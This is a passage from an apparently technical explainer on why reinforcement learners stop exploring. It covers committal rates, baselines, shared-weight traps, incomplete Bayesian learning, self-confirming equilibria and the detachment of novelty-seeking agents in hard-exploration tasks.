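| 3 | 0.928 | 0.386 | 0.785 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.374 | 0.838 | 0.227 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.365 | 1 | 0 |

For the natural gradient, the next factors are 0.986, 0.994, 0.997 and 0.999, and the product converges to about 0.365. So in about 36% of runs the agent never pulls the better arm. Another 6% of runs go wrong when the agent pulls the better arm first and the worse arm second. The update divides the second pull's reward by its small probability, which raises the probability of pulling the worse arm to 99%.

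Plain gradient updates also shift the policy towards the worse arm while the agent keeps pulling it, but each update is smaller than the last because it contains the factor 1 − π(a). The chance that the agent has not yet tried the better arm is about 3% after 100 pulls and keeps falling towards zero.

### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this comparison into a general test. Imagine that the agent pulls the same arm a at every step, forever, and ask how fast the policy becomes certain of it. The *committal rate* is

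$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\Big\}.$$

The committal rate is 1 if the probability of pulling any other arm shrinks like 1/t, 2 if it shrinks like 1/t², and infinite if it shrinks exponentially. The theorem is that an algorithm can converge to the best arm with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every suboptimal arm that it might pull.

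The probability of pulling arm a forever is π₁(a)π₂(a)π₃(a)…. If no factor is zero, this product is positive exactly when the sum of the terms 1 − πₜ(a) is finite. Each term is the probability of trying another arm at step t. If it shrinks like 1/t, the agent will eventually try another arm, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. If it shrinks exponentially, the agent may never do so, because a decreasing geometric series has a finite sum.

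The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1 and just passes. Under the natural gradient, every pull adds at least ηr(a) to the logit, so the committal rate is infinite and the algorithm fails. Mei and colleagues describe a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating, in which each pull of an arm makes the next one more likely. (Greedy and Bayesian learners, which keep explicit estimates of what each arm pays, can also stop trying the best arm, but for a different reason.)

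A low committal rate doesn't guarantee successful learning. A policy that never changes has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing, and a policy that lowers the probability of each action it has just taken may never converge.

The theorem implies that algorithms with no outside information about which arm is best, and that meet a mild technical condition, can converge to the optimum with probability 1 no faster than 1/t. Any faster algorithm of this kind must have some chance of settling on the wrong arm. Mei and colleagues think this explains why TRPO and PPO give such different results with different seeds. They address the problem by running several copies and keeping the best. In the two-arm example, the chance that five independent runs all fail to try the better arm is about 0.6%.

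The explanation of seed sensitivity is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for the practical algorithms. The theorem covers the pure natural gradient, whereas PPO limits how far each update can move the policy and usually comes with an entropy bonus. Mei and colleagues left the effect of these additions as an open question. Designers add the bonus partly to keep the policy from committing too early, but it doesn't always work, as entropy collapse in language models shows.

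Their analysis also assumed rewards without noise. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, cites a later proof, from 2024, that the plain gradient converges to the best arm almost surely with any learning rate, even when the rewards are noisy. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) extends this to the case where an outside process keeps shifting all rewards up or down by a bounded amount.

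Lattimore's own result shows that this may help little within a realistic time. He considered two arms with almost equal rewards and many with much lower rewards. The policy starts uniform, and at first the agent mostly learns to avoid the bad arms. Meanwhile, unless the learning rate is very small, noise makes the policy favour one of the two good arms at random. By the time the policy has all but stopped choosing the bad arms, one good arm has nearly all the probability, and it may be the worse of the two.

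To prevent this, the learning rate must be of the order of the squared gap between the two arms, or about 0.0001 for a gap of 0.01. With only two arms in total, a learning rate just below the gap would be enough. Lattimore worked with a continuous-time approximation, which he believes but has not proved to be accurate. His result doesn't contradict the convergence proofs, because the number of arms it requires grows with the logarithm of the length of the run. For a fixed number of arms, it therefore covers a very long but finite run. Nothing in the starting conditions favoured the wrong arm, so the path dependence here comes entirely from the seed.

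### Baselines

In the two-arm example every reward was positive, so every pull strengthened the pulled arm. Once a baseline b = 0.9 is subtracted from the reward, pulling the better arm adds 0.1/π(a) to its logit, and pulling the worse arm subtracts 0.1/π(a) from its logit. Either pull now makes the better arm more likely, and the 36% failure disappears.

Baselines don't change the average gradient, and researchers long valued them only for reducing its noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that baselines also affect where learning ends up. They used the natural gradient on three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, and shifted the baseline up or down by 0.5 from the value that minimises the gradient's variance. Both shifts give the same variance, so if only the gradient's average and variance mattered, learning would be similar under both.

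With the lower baseline, policies quickly became deterministic, and some of the 15 runs settled on the second arm. With the higher one, all 15 ended on the best arm, though sometimes more slowly. Some runs also failed to settle on the best arm with the minimum-variance baseline, and Chung and colleagues proved that this can happen with positive probability. They call the behaviour under a low baseline *committal*, because most rewards exceed the baseline and the agent repeats what it has done, whereas under a high baseline most rewards fall short and the agent tries something else, which they call *non-committal*.

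Larger policy-gradient steps make a policy more likely to commit to a worse action. Chung and colleagues tested three step sizes on a two-armed bandit whose arms pay 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1 and 100 runs per setting. As the step size increased, the share of runs that settled on the arm paying 0 rose from 5% to 14% to 22%.

They repeated the comparison in a gridworld with four rooms, where nearby rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest room contained a goal worth 1. Policies with lower baselines lost their randomness faster and tended to get stuck. With the lowest baseline, the agent's final policy reached no goal within the time limit. Policies with higher baselines earned more reward, although they did not fully converge either. The pattern carried over from bandits to a task with many steps, but the experiment used exact action values, which a real agent doesn't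 have.

The usual baseline is an estimate of the state's value. In Chung and colleagues' bandit, every run that used the true value as the baseline reached the best arm. In the corridor, the true value of square 3 under the coin-tossing policy is 3.25. If the first five episodes all end on square 1 and return 1, a baseline of 3.25 turns each return into −2.25, and the update makes the steps to the left less likely. But an agent that estimates the value from those same five episodes gets 1, so every return equals the baseline and the update is zero. This is better than strengthening the wrong habit, but the estimate stays at 1, and the steps to the left are not discouraged, until an episode returns 10.

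Chung and colleagues' more general remedy is to let a different policy choose the actions. The natural gradient then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, provided that this policy gives every arm at least a minimum probability that shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, and that the updates divide by the probabilities with which it chose the arms. The agent's growing confidence in one arm then no longer determines how often it pulls the others.

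### Policies that share weights

All the guarantees so far assume that each action in each state has its own logit. A neural network computes its logits from shared weights, so raising one may lower another. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest version of this, in which each arm has a fixed list of features and its logit is a weighted sum of them.

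In one example, four arms give rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the policy has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. The logits of the four arms, in order, are −2w₂, w₂, −w₁ and 2w₁. Raising the best arm's logit requires lowering w₂, which also lowers the second arm's logit. If training starts with both weights at 3, the policy moves to the second arm and stays there. Lin and colleagues proved that for some starting points this happens at any learning rate, even with exact gradients.

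The policy gets trapped as it does in the three-arm bandit, but here it never escapes. When the policy favours the second arm, the arms paying 7 and 6 bring the average reward below the second arm's, and this pushes w₂ up. Every increase in w₂ lowers the best arm's logit twice as fast as it raises the second arm's. The best arm's probability therefore shrinks faster than those of the two poor arms, so its downward effect on w₂ never outweighs their upward effect.

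Swapping the features of the second and third arms removes the trap, and the policy then reaches the best arm from any start with a suitable learning rate. Lin and colleagues show that convergence depends on whether some choice of weights ranks the arms in the same order as their rewards. With the swapped features, setting both weights to −1 gives logits of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which are in the right order. No choice of weights does this with the original features. If such a ranking exists and no two arms have the same mean reward, sampled gradient updates also converge to the best arm with any constant learning rate.

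How closely the features can reproduce the rewards, a more familiar measure, doesn't predict success. In another example, the features can reproduce the rewards exactly, yet from some starting points the policy never reaches the best arm. These are proofs about very small linear models, and nobody knows how often large networks contain such traps. But they show that a policy gradient may never reach the best arm, whereas the results with separate logits seemed to guarantee that it eventually would.

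### Ray interference

Sharing weights can also make an agent learn one skill at the expense of others. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a bandit with two situations and two arms, where a different arm is correct in each situation. One weight is common to both situations and favours one arm over the other, so changing it to help in the first situation does harm in the second. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations. Write s₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and s₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). Each is largest when the agent chooses correctly half the time, and zero when it is always right or always wrong. With exact gradients and very small steps, J₁ changes at the rate

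$$\dot J_1 = s_1\,(2s_1 - s_2),$$

and J₂ changes at the rate s₂(2s₂ − s₁). In the bracket for J₁, the 2s₁ comes from what the agent learns in the first situation, and the −s₂ is interference from the other.

Suppose J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.3. Then J₂ rises at a rate of about 0.069 while J₁ falls at 0.003, so the weaker skill gets worse even though the agent faces both situations equally often and is trained to improve in both. Once the agent has mastered the second situation, the interference fades and it begins to learn the first. By then J₁ may be very small. At 0.01, it rises at a rate of only about 0.0002, so the learning curve is flat for a long time. When both skills start near zero, the chance of starting in a region where one suppresses the other is over 50%.

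Schaul and colleagues found that these plateaus require both shared weights and on-policy data. When they gave each situation its own weights, there was little plateauing. When they kept the shared weights but trained on the correct answers, as in supervised learning, the plateaus vanished, although the two skills interfered with each other just as much. Choosing arms uniformly at random during training also removed them. About 20% of the on-policy runs passed through a stretch where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or below.

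In supervised learning, the learning signal for a skill is proportional to 1 − J, where J is performance, so it is largest when performance is worst. With on-policy data, the signal is proportional to J(1 − J), because the agent gets a reward to learn from only when it happens to choose correctly. The signal is therefore almost zero when performance is near zero. Mixing in 10% random actions keeps it above zero, and Schaul and colleagues write that this advantage of off-policy data surprised some of them.

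The problem grew with the number of skills. In runs with eight mutually interfering situations, the agent typically learned a few at first and the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The agent's own choices kept useful rewards scarce, and the shared weights made them scarcer. The network could still learn from good data throughout, so the plateaus were not caused by a loss of its ability to learn.

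It is unclear how much of this happens in large agents. Schaul and colleagues suggest that plateaus on Atari games may come from interference between skills, such as eating pellets and avoiding ghosts in Ms Pac-Man. They did not test this, but they propose fixing the data distribution, or changing the network's size or structure, to see whether the plateaus go away. They also note that many deep reinforcement learning agents show no plateaus, perhaps because of positive transfer between skills or because common training techniques happen to help.

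## Wrong beliefs that are never tested

The natural gradient can settle on a lucky arm because its updates commit too fast, and Lin and colleagues' linear policies get trapped because their arms share weights. A learner with neither fault can still stop trying the best option before finding out that it is the best, even if it keeps an exact record for every action, revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans its experiments optimally. Economists call this *incomplete learning* and were proving theorems about it in the 1970s.

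### A safe arm and a risky arm

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two arms. The safe arm always pays 0.45, and the learner knows this. The risky arm is better on average, paying 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The learner doesn't know that probability and starts with a uniform prior, treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It is greedy, so it always pulls the arm with the higher expected payoff given what it has seen.

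After s successes and f failures on the risky arm, Bayes' rule gives an expected payoff of

$$\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

| Results on the risky arm so far | Expected payoff | Next pull | Chance of this sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | risky | 1 |
| failure | 0.333 | safe, from now on | 0.4 |
| success | 0.667 | risky | 0.6 |
| success, failure | 0.500 | risky | 0.24 |
| success, failure, failure | 0.400 | safe, from now on | 0.096 |

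In about half of runs (0.4 + 0.096), the learner drops the risky arm, which is the better one, within three pulls. It never returns, because pulling the safe arm gives no information about the risky one, so its estimate for the risky arm stays at 0.333 or 0.4 however long the run lasts. In some of the other runs the learner drops the risky arm later, which brings the total to about 61%. In the remaining 39% it pulls the risky arm forever and its estimate converges to 0.6.

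More data at the start makes these failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, review earlier proofs that a greedy learner fails with substantial probability even if it begins with many samples of each arm, and that modest optimism doesn't prevent this. Their own theorem concerns a long sequence of people who share all their results, such as users of an AI system who pass on the prompts that worked. Each person makes several choices in a row, so they have some reason to experiment early to improve their later choices. With two arms and a small penalty per pull, the group still has a positive probability of giving up on the better arm, for any fixed number of choices per person.

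### The hot stove effect

If the risky arm instead paid 1 with probability 0.45, the two arms would be equally good, but the greedy learner would still eventually abandon the risky arm with probability 1. Its estimate would fluctuate around 0.45, and the first time it fell below that value, the learner would switch to the safe arm permanently. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the learner keeps pulling the arm and the estimate comes back down. This asymmetry underlies Kumar and colleagues' corrective feedback.

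In 2001 the organisation researchers Jerker Denrell and James March named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then won't sit on a cold one either. They argued that any learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will tend to avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even when they are no worse than the familiar ones.

The same asymmetry distorts simple averages. If the greedy learner pulls the earlier arm that pays 0.6 at most three times and records its average payoff, the mean of these averages across runs is 0.44, although every pull has a 0.6 chance of success. In 40% of runs, the first pull fails and the learner stops with an average of 0. Another 9.6% of runs end with one success in three pulls, 28.8% with two, and 21.6% with three. The mean falls below 0.6 because an unlucky start ends the sampling and leaves the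 low average uncorrected, while a lucky start leads to more pulls, which tend to bring a high average down.

Pooling the pulls from thousands of such runs gives a success rate of 60%, so the bias comes from averaging within each run. An agent can't correct it by pooling because it has only its own run. If a learner chooses at random with known probabilities, weighting each outcome by one over the probability of the choice, as Kilbertus and colleagues did for loans, corrects the bias. This doesn't work for a greedy learner, because its probability of pulling the rejected arm is zero.

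### When giving up is the best plan

Even a learner that plans ahead can abandon the risky arm for good. It tries the arm more often than a greedy learner, which ignores the future, because it takes into account the value of what it could learn.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a shop's possible prices as the arms of a bandit. The seller doesn't know how demand depends on price and learns about a price only by charging it. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted profits, judged by the seller's starting beliefs. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) describe the result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, a seller who follows this policy is not, in general, certain to ever learn the truth about demand.

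The two arms above show why. Suppose the learner plans optimally with a discount factor γ of 0.9. After one initial failure, it pulls the risky arm again, even though the expected payoff has fallen to 0.333, because a success would justify further pulls. After two initial failures, it switches to the safe arm for good. The first two pulls both fail in 16% of runs, so the optimal learner abandons the better arm in those runs.

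The reason is that discounting puts a ceiling on the value of information. Let θ be the risky arm's true probability of paying. If the learner's expected payoff for that arm is m, one more pull costs it 0.45 − m. The most that the pull could gain is the benefit of learning θ exactly and acting on it ever after, which is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\theta-0.45,\,0)\big].$$

After n failures and no successes, the expectation is 0.55ⁿ⁺²/(n + 2). With γ = 0.99, the multiplier in front is 99. After five failures, another pull loses 0.307 in expected immediate reward and could gain at most 0.215 later, so even this very patient learner gives up. About 1% of runs begin with five failures. A learner with a higher γ gives up later. But for any γ below 1 the multiplier is finite, while each further failure cuts the expectation by at least 45% and raises the immediate loss towards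 0.45, so enough failures in a row will still make the learner give up.

Later theorems show how general this is. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, considered independent arms whose rewards follow one of a finite number of possible distributions. They proved that whichever arm the optimal strategy selects at any point has a positive chance of remaining the optimal choice forever. Because the arms are independent, pulling one gives no information about the others, so the learner may never try a better one. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed in a more general model that discounting future rewards leads to incomplete learning, even though the learner follows the optimal rule of pulling the arm with the highest *Gittins index*.

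*Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* (Kelly, 1981) shows that, for arms that pay 1 or 0, the optimal strategy approaches a simple rule as discounting disappears (γ approaches 1). The learner looks at the arms with the fewest failures so far and pulls the one with the most successes. Unless it finds an arm that never fails, it never abandons any arm for good, because the failures of the arm it is pulling eventually send it back to the others.

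This thoroughness lowers the learner's reward. If both arms are unknown and give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.45, Kelly's rule keeps their failure counts about equal. The learner then pulls the better arm roughly 58% of the time and the worse arm 42%, for an average reward of 0.537, when always pulling the better arm would earn 0.6. It ends up with almost exact estimates of both probabilities but makes little use of them. The rule describes the limit as γ approaches 1, so it doesn't contradict the results with discounting. A learner with a fixed γ below 1 departs from the rule once its records are long enough.

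Researchers disagree about whether complete learning should be the aim. One school, which Jacko (2019) traces to Herbert Robbins in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, puts identifying the better arm in the long run ahead of the rewards collected on the way. A second school, which grew out of John Gittins's work, uses the discount factor to determine how much learning is worth. For a Gittins learner, abandoning the better arm after two failures was a reasonable choice that turned out badly. It may still be a bad outcome for the agent's designer, who may care about what the agent does long after the discounted rewards have become negligible.

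### Self-confirming equilibrium

These learners end up in what game theorists call a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs, and the beliefs need to be correct only along the path that play actually takes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) introduced this as a weaker form of Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others would actually do, including in situations that never come up. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs, so they have no reason to change, and their beliefs about what would happen off that path can stay false indefinitely.

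A single learner fits the definition if one treats its environment as the other player. The greedy learner that has dropped the risky arm correctly believes that the safe arm yields 0.45 and wrongly believes that the risky arm yields 0.333. Staying with the safe arm is the best reply to those beliefs, and every reward the learner receives is consistent with them. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the best reply to the actual environment is to pull the risky arm.

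In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) show that an expected-utility maximiser who faces the same decision repeatedly, with random conditions drawn independently each time, ends in a self-confirming equilibrium, even if it cares about the future and experiments along the way. They also consider learners who prefer known odds to unknown ones. Such a learner comes to know the odds of the actions it chooses often, and then prefers those actions to untried ones just because they are familiar. The paper calls these actions "certainty traps". In its examples, a stronger dislike of unknown odds makes the learner less likely to reach the objectively best action.

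How long a false belief lasts depends on how far the situations it concerns are from usual behaviour. Levine and Fudenberg's later paper, *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005), illustrates this with the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused man had to leap into the river. If he sank, the accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. This relied on the false belief that the river drowns the guilty more often than the innocent. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would not have lasted, because patient young people would commit a few crimes, find that lightning doesn't punish them, and go on committing crimes. A potential false accuser, however, can act only after a crime, and fear of the river keeps crime rare. Learning whether false accusations are safe would therefore be of little use, so even patient and rational accusers don't try one.

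Impatient learners, who don't experiment, can hold a wide range of false beliefs in the long run. Enough patience restores a Nash equilibrium, but false beliefs about events two or more steps off the path can survive it. The paper gives a game in which three players move in turn. Each may stop the game, taking 1 and leaving the others nothing, or pass, and if all three pass, each gets 2. If the second player wrongly believes that the third would stop, the second stops too, and the first, expecting this, stops at once. The third player would have passed but never gets a turn. (Agents that train against copies of themselves can fix on conventions in much the same way, and separate runs may fix on incompatible ones.)

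Suppose the corridor agent that always steps left makes a single exploratory move from square 3 to square 4. Its policy then takes it back to square 1, where it gets its usual reward of 1. Stepping right therefore seems no better than stepping left, which is true for an agent that will go left afterwards. The belief that needs testing is about stepping right on square 8, five steps from square 3. An agent that learns action values has some estimate for that action, but the estimate comes from its initial weights or from generalising over the squares it does visit, and no reward ever corrects it.

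### How much exploration is enough

The usual remedy is to have the learner try every action in every state infinitely often. Averages then converge to the true values, so incomplete learning, the hot stove effect and the bias in adaptively gathered averages all disappear in the long run. A self-confirming equilibrium with false beliefs about the environment can't persist, since no action stays untested. The learner must also come to prefer the action that looks best, and Kelly's limiting rule doesn't make this preference strong enough.

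Exploration can shrink over time, but not too quickly, for the same reason that a policy's committal rate must not be too high. A learner that tries the arm it thinks worse with probability 1/t at step t just passes, but it can expect only about 14 such tries in the first million steps. Fourteen tries are thin evidence. An arm that pays 0.6 yields six successes or fewer in 14 pulls about 15% of the time, and a learner that saw this would still rank it below 0.45 after a million steps. "Infinitely often" is a promise about the limit, and in the corridor the epsilon-greedy agent, whose wait for square 9 is enormous, satisfies it too. (Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to saved distant states before exploring further, shortens that wait.)

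Optimistic initial estimates are another way to make a learner explore. If the greedy learner starts with ten imaginary successes recorded for the risky arm, it abandons a risky arm with an average reward of 0.6 in at most about 0.1% of runs, compared with 61% without those successes. But it then needs at least 13 failures to give up on a risky arm that is actually bad.

A learner can learn the truth while giving up little of the reward it expects under its own beliefs. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved that a discounting learner's beliefs converge under general conditions, though not always to the truth. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (1989), they showed that for any chosen margin, some policy within that margin of optimal learns every parameter the data can identify. Other policies within the same margin behave very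 differently in the limit, so near-optimal rewards don't show that learning is complete.

Trying an action many times does not help if its results are uninformative. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller can charge any price p from 0.5 to 1.5 and knows that a customer buys with probability either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so no number of sales at that price can distinguish them. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two thirds, and maximises the expected revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. The seller learns nothing from the result and so keeps charging 1, losing 8% of the achievable revenue if the first formula is true and 6% if the second is. Prices can also converge to 1 from other starting beliefs. McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen to a seller who plans optimally and discounts future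 revenue.

The remedy in that problem is to avoid prices near 1. Harrison and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast if every price keeps the two predicted probabilities at least a fixed distance apart. Two small modifications of the short-sighted policy keep the total expected loss, relative to a seller who knows the demand, below a constant no matter how many customers arrive.

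Some problems need no deliberate exploration. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of an urn of black, yellow and green balls, a third of them black. Someone who bets on a colour and learns only whether the bet won finds out nothing about the number of yellow balls by betting on black. If the dealer shows the ball, every bet is equally informative, so a wrong belief can't keep the bettor from seeing evidence against it. The same is true of a model trained to label photographs, because it sees the correct label whatever it predicts. Varied situations can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs that greedy learners do nearly as well as possible when the descriptions of the situation vary enough between decisions and rewards depend linearly on them. The arm that looks best then changes from one situation to the next, so the learner tries different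 arms anyway.

### When the learner's model is wrong

Exploring forever helps a learner whose model can represent the truth. Suppose a learner can choose a setting of 0, 1 or 2, with average rewards of 0.5, 0 and 0.7, but its model assumes that reward is a linear function of the setting. Before each choice, it fits a line to all its data by least squares. It then picks the setting with the highest predicted reward 90% of the time and a random setting the other 10%.

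If the learner has mostly been choosing setting 0, the fitted line passes close to 0.5 there. Poor results at setting 1 pull the line down and good results at setting 2 pull it up, leaving a slight downward slope. The line predicts 0.49 for setting 0 and 0.46 for setting 2, so the learner stays with setting 0. If it has mostly been choosing setting 2, the line slopes upwards, predicting 0.26 for setting 0 and 0.69 for setting 2, so it stays with setting 2. Either habit lasts forever, even though the learner tries every setting infinitely often and has clear records that setting 2 yields 0.7. Early behaviour determines which habit it acquires. If it always chose at random, the line would slope upwards and favour setting 2, so the wrong habit persists in this case because its data outweigh the small share of random data.

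Each habit is close to what Esponda and Pouzo, in 2016, named a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. The term is partly named after Robert Berk, who proved a theorem about a learner with the wrong model and a fixed source of data. The learner's beliefs settle on whichever of the model's parameters fit the data best, even if none fits well. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the learner's own action generates the data, and that action is a best reply to the parameters that best fit the data. Unlike in a self-confirming equilibrium, the learner's beliefs don't have to match the observed outcomes exactly, only as closely as its model allows.

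Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) showed in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that only the *uniform* equilibria among these can be long-run outcomes of learning. Roughly, an equilibrium is uniform if its action remains a best reply whichever of the equally well-fitting models the learner comes to believe. For any equilibrium that meets a strict version of this condition, some initial beliefs make it the long-run outcome with probability arbitrarily close to 1. When a problem has several such equilibria, the initial beliefs can therefore determine which one the learner reaches.

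A wrong model can also combine with selective data to produce a systematic bias. He (2022), in *Mislearning from censored data*, considered people who take draws one after another and stop when an early draw is good enough. The records they leave to others contain runs of bad draws but no runs of good ones. Readers who commit the gambler's fallacy expect bad luck to reverse itself, so they think runs of bad draws should be rarer than they are. They attribute these runs to poor underlying odds, and their beliefs about the odds converge to an estimate that is too pessimistic.

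When several explanations fit the data equally well, chance may play less of a part than expected in which one an agent comes to believe. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, describes a worker with a poor record. Either she has no ability, or her circumstances exactly cancel the ability she has. The second explanation requires two quantities to take exact values and the first requires only one, so as data from a fixed source accumulate, her belief concentrates on the first, whatever smooth prior she started with. When her actions also affect the data, there may be no belief she can settle on, and her behaviour can cycle indefinitely, even if her model contains the truth. Jin applies the theory to agents that act on a neural network's predictions, since many different weight settings produce the same predictions.

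## Losing promising states in hard-exploration problems

The greedy learner that dropped the risky arm never found out how good it was. An agent can also fail to return to a part of its environment that it has already reached and has good reason to explore further. Researchers have studied this mostly in *hard-exploration* problems, where random behaviour almost never earns a reward.

### Sparse and deceptive rewards

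A reward is *sparse* if the agent has to take many correct actions before it receives any. Suppose a corridor has n squares and two actions on each square, one of which leads onward while the other ends the episode with nothing. An agent that acts at random reaches the far end with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}.$$

An agent acting at random has about a one in a thousand chance of success for n = 10, one in a million for n = 20 and one in 10³⁰ for n = 100. The nine-square corridor was much easier because an agent could undo a wrong step there. Practice doesn't improve these odds before the first success, because every return is zero until then. The plain policy-gradient update is therefore also zero, and the agent keeps acting at random.

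A reward is *deceptive* if following it leads away from the best behaviour. The nine-square corridor is deceptive because of the small reward near the start. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) describes a harsher case. The Atari game Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards, scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Agents trained on it learned to stand still or shuffle back and forth near the start. A designer can create the same trap by accident. For example, a robot rewarded for finding disaster survivors but penalised for damaging itself will usually get damaged long before it finds anyone, so it learns to stay put.

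The other standard test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. Agents without a special exploration method scored 2,500 or less, even after as many as 22 billion frames.

### Rewards for novelty

The usual remedy is to reward novelty. In the simplest form, the agent counts its visits and receives a reward of 1/√k for entering a state for the kth time, so the reward is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In the corridor with n correct moves, the agent then gets a reward it can learn from on square 5, long before it reaches the end.

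Counting visits fails when hardly any two states are identical, as with video frames. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) rewards the agent for prediction error. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first one's output on the states the agent visits. The error, and so the reward, is large on unfamiliar states. With this reward, the policy-gradient algorithm PPO passed the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. Without it, PPO averaged 2,497 on Montezuma's Revenge and scored 0 on Venture. On Gravitar, PPO with the reward did not consistently beat PPO alone.

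Novelty rewards shrink as the agent collects them, but a learned novelty reward can also grow back by accident. In the game Jamesbond, *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) tracked the reward for scenes just before the character's death. The reward fell between 20 million and 60 million frames of training but was higher again at 100 million, apparently because the predicting network had forgotten those scenes. Rewards that return this way are for scenes the network has forgotten, which may not be where the agent still needs to explore.

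### Detachment

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) attribute the poor results of earlier agents to two failures. The first is *detachment*, in which the agent loses track of a promising region and stops returning to it.

In one example, an agent starts on a square between two unexplored corridors, west and east, each 20 squares long. The only task reward is at the far end of the west corridor, but the agent also receives a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to a square.

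1. The agent happens to turn west first. Over 100 episodes, the novelty reward teaches it to walk ten squares in. Another visit to the first western square now pays about 0.1, while square 11 would pay 1.
2. A random action takes the agent east. The first eastern square pays 1, ten times as much as its western counterpart, so the update makes turning east more likely.
3. The agent spends the next 400 episodes exploring the east corridor to its end and finds nothing. Meanwhile its network loses the moves for the west corridor, because networks tend to lose skills that they no longer practise. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.
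4. The east corridor is used up. Square 11 in the west would still pay 1, but the agent has to relearn the route to it, and the squares at the entrance now pay a tenth of what they paid the first time.

The early policy used up the novelty reward along the western route before reaching the end, and later training does not bring it back. If the agent needed that reward to learn the route, it is unlikely to relearn the route without it. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that adding the reward back slowly doesn't help much, because the same cycle can then repeat forever. A replay buffer could preserve the route, but only if it were large enough to still hold the western episodes when the agent needed them.

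Detachment in this example requires forgetting as well as a used-up reward. An agent with a separate table entry for every square would keep its high estimates for the west corridor while it was away, and would go back once the east stopped giving reward. The harm lasts, however, because of missing data. The network could relearn the west corridor from new episodes there, but the agent doesn't gather them.

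Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, tested a setting close to this thought experiment. The agent's first action takes it into one of two chains of H steps. At every step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end, so random play reaches the end of a chain with probability 10⁻ᴴ. Each correct step gives a reward of −1/H and a dead end gives 0, which makes the task deceptive as well as sparse. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, and the agent cannot tell at the start which is which.

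| Share of 20 runs that found the better end | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO alone learned to go straight to a dead end on the longer chains. With the novelty reward, it reached the end of one chain, but its policy then quickly became deterministic and it never went back to the other. It succeeded about as often as it would have by picking one of the two chains at random. Agarwal and colleagues also call this forgetting, but they describe a simpler cause than the one in the two-corridor story. The policy stopped sampling the first action that led to the other chain, whether or not any novelty reward remained there.

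PC-PG keeps the policies it has trained so far as a "policy cover". It gives a bonus for states that these policies, taken together, rarely visit, and it starts each new round of training from states they reach. PC-PG can therefore return to a region that the latest policy no longer visits by using an older one. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the number of samples PC-PG needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Without such exploration, the number of samples that policy-gradient methods need can grow exponentially with the horizon.

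### Derailment

A novelty reward can draw an agent back to a distant state only if the agent can still reach it. In *derailment*, the agent's random exploration keeps taking it off the route.

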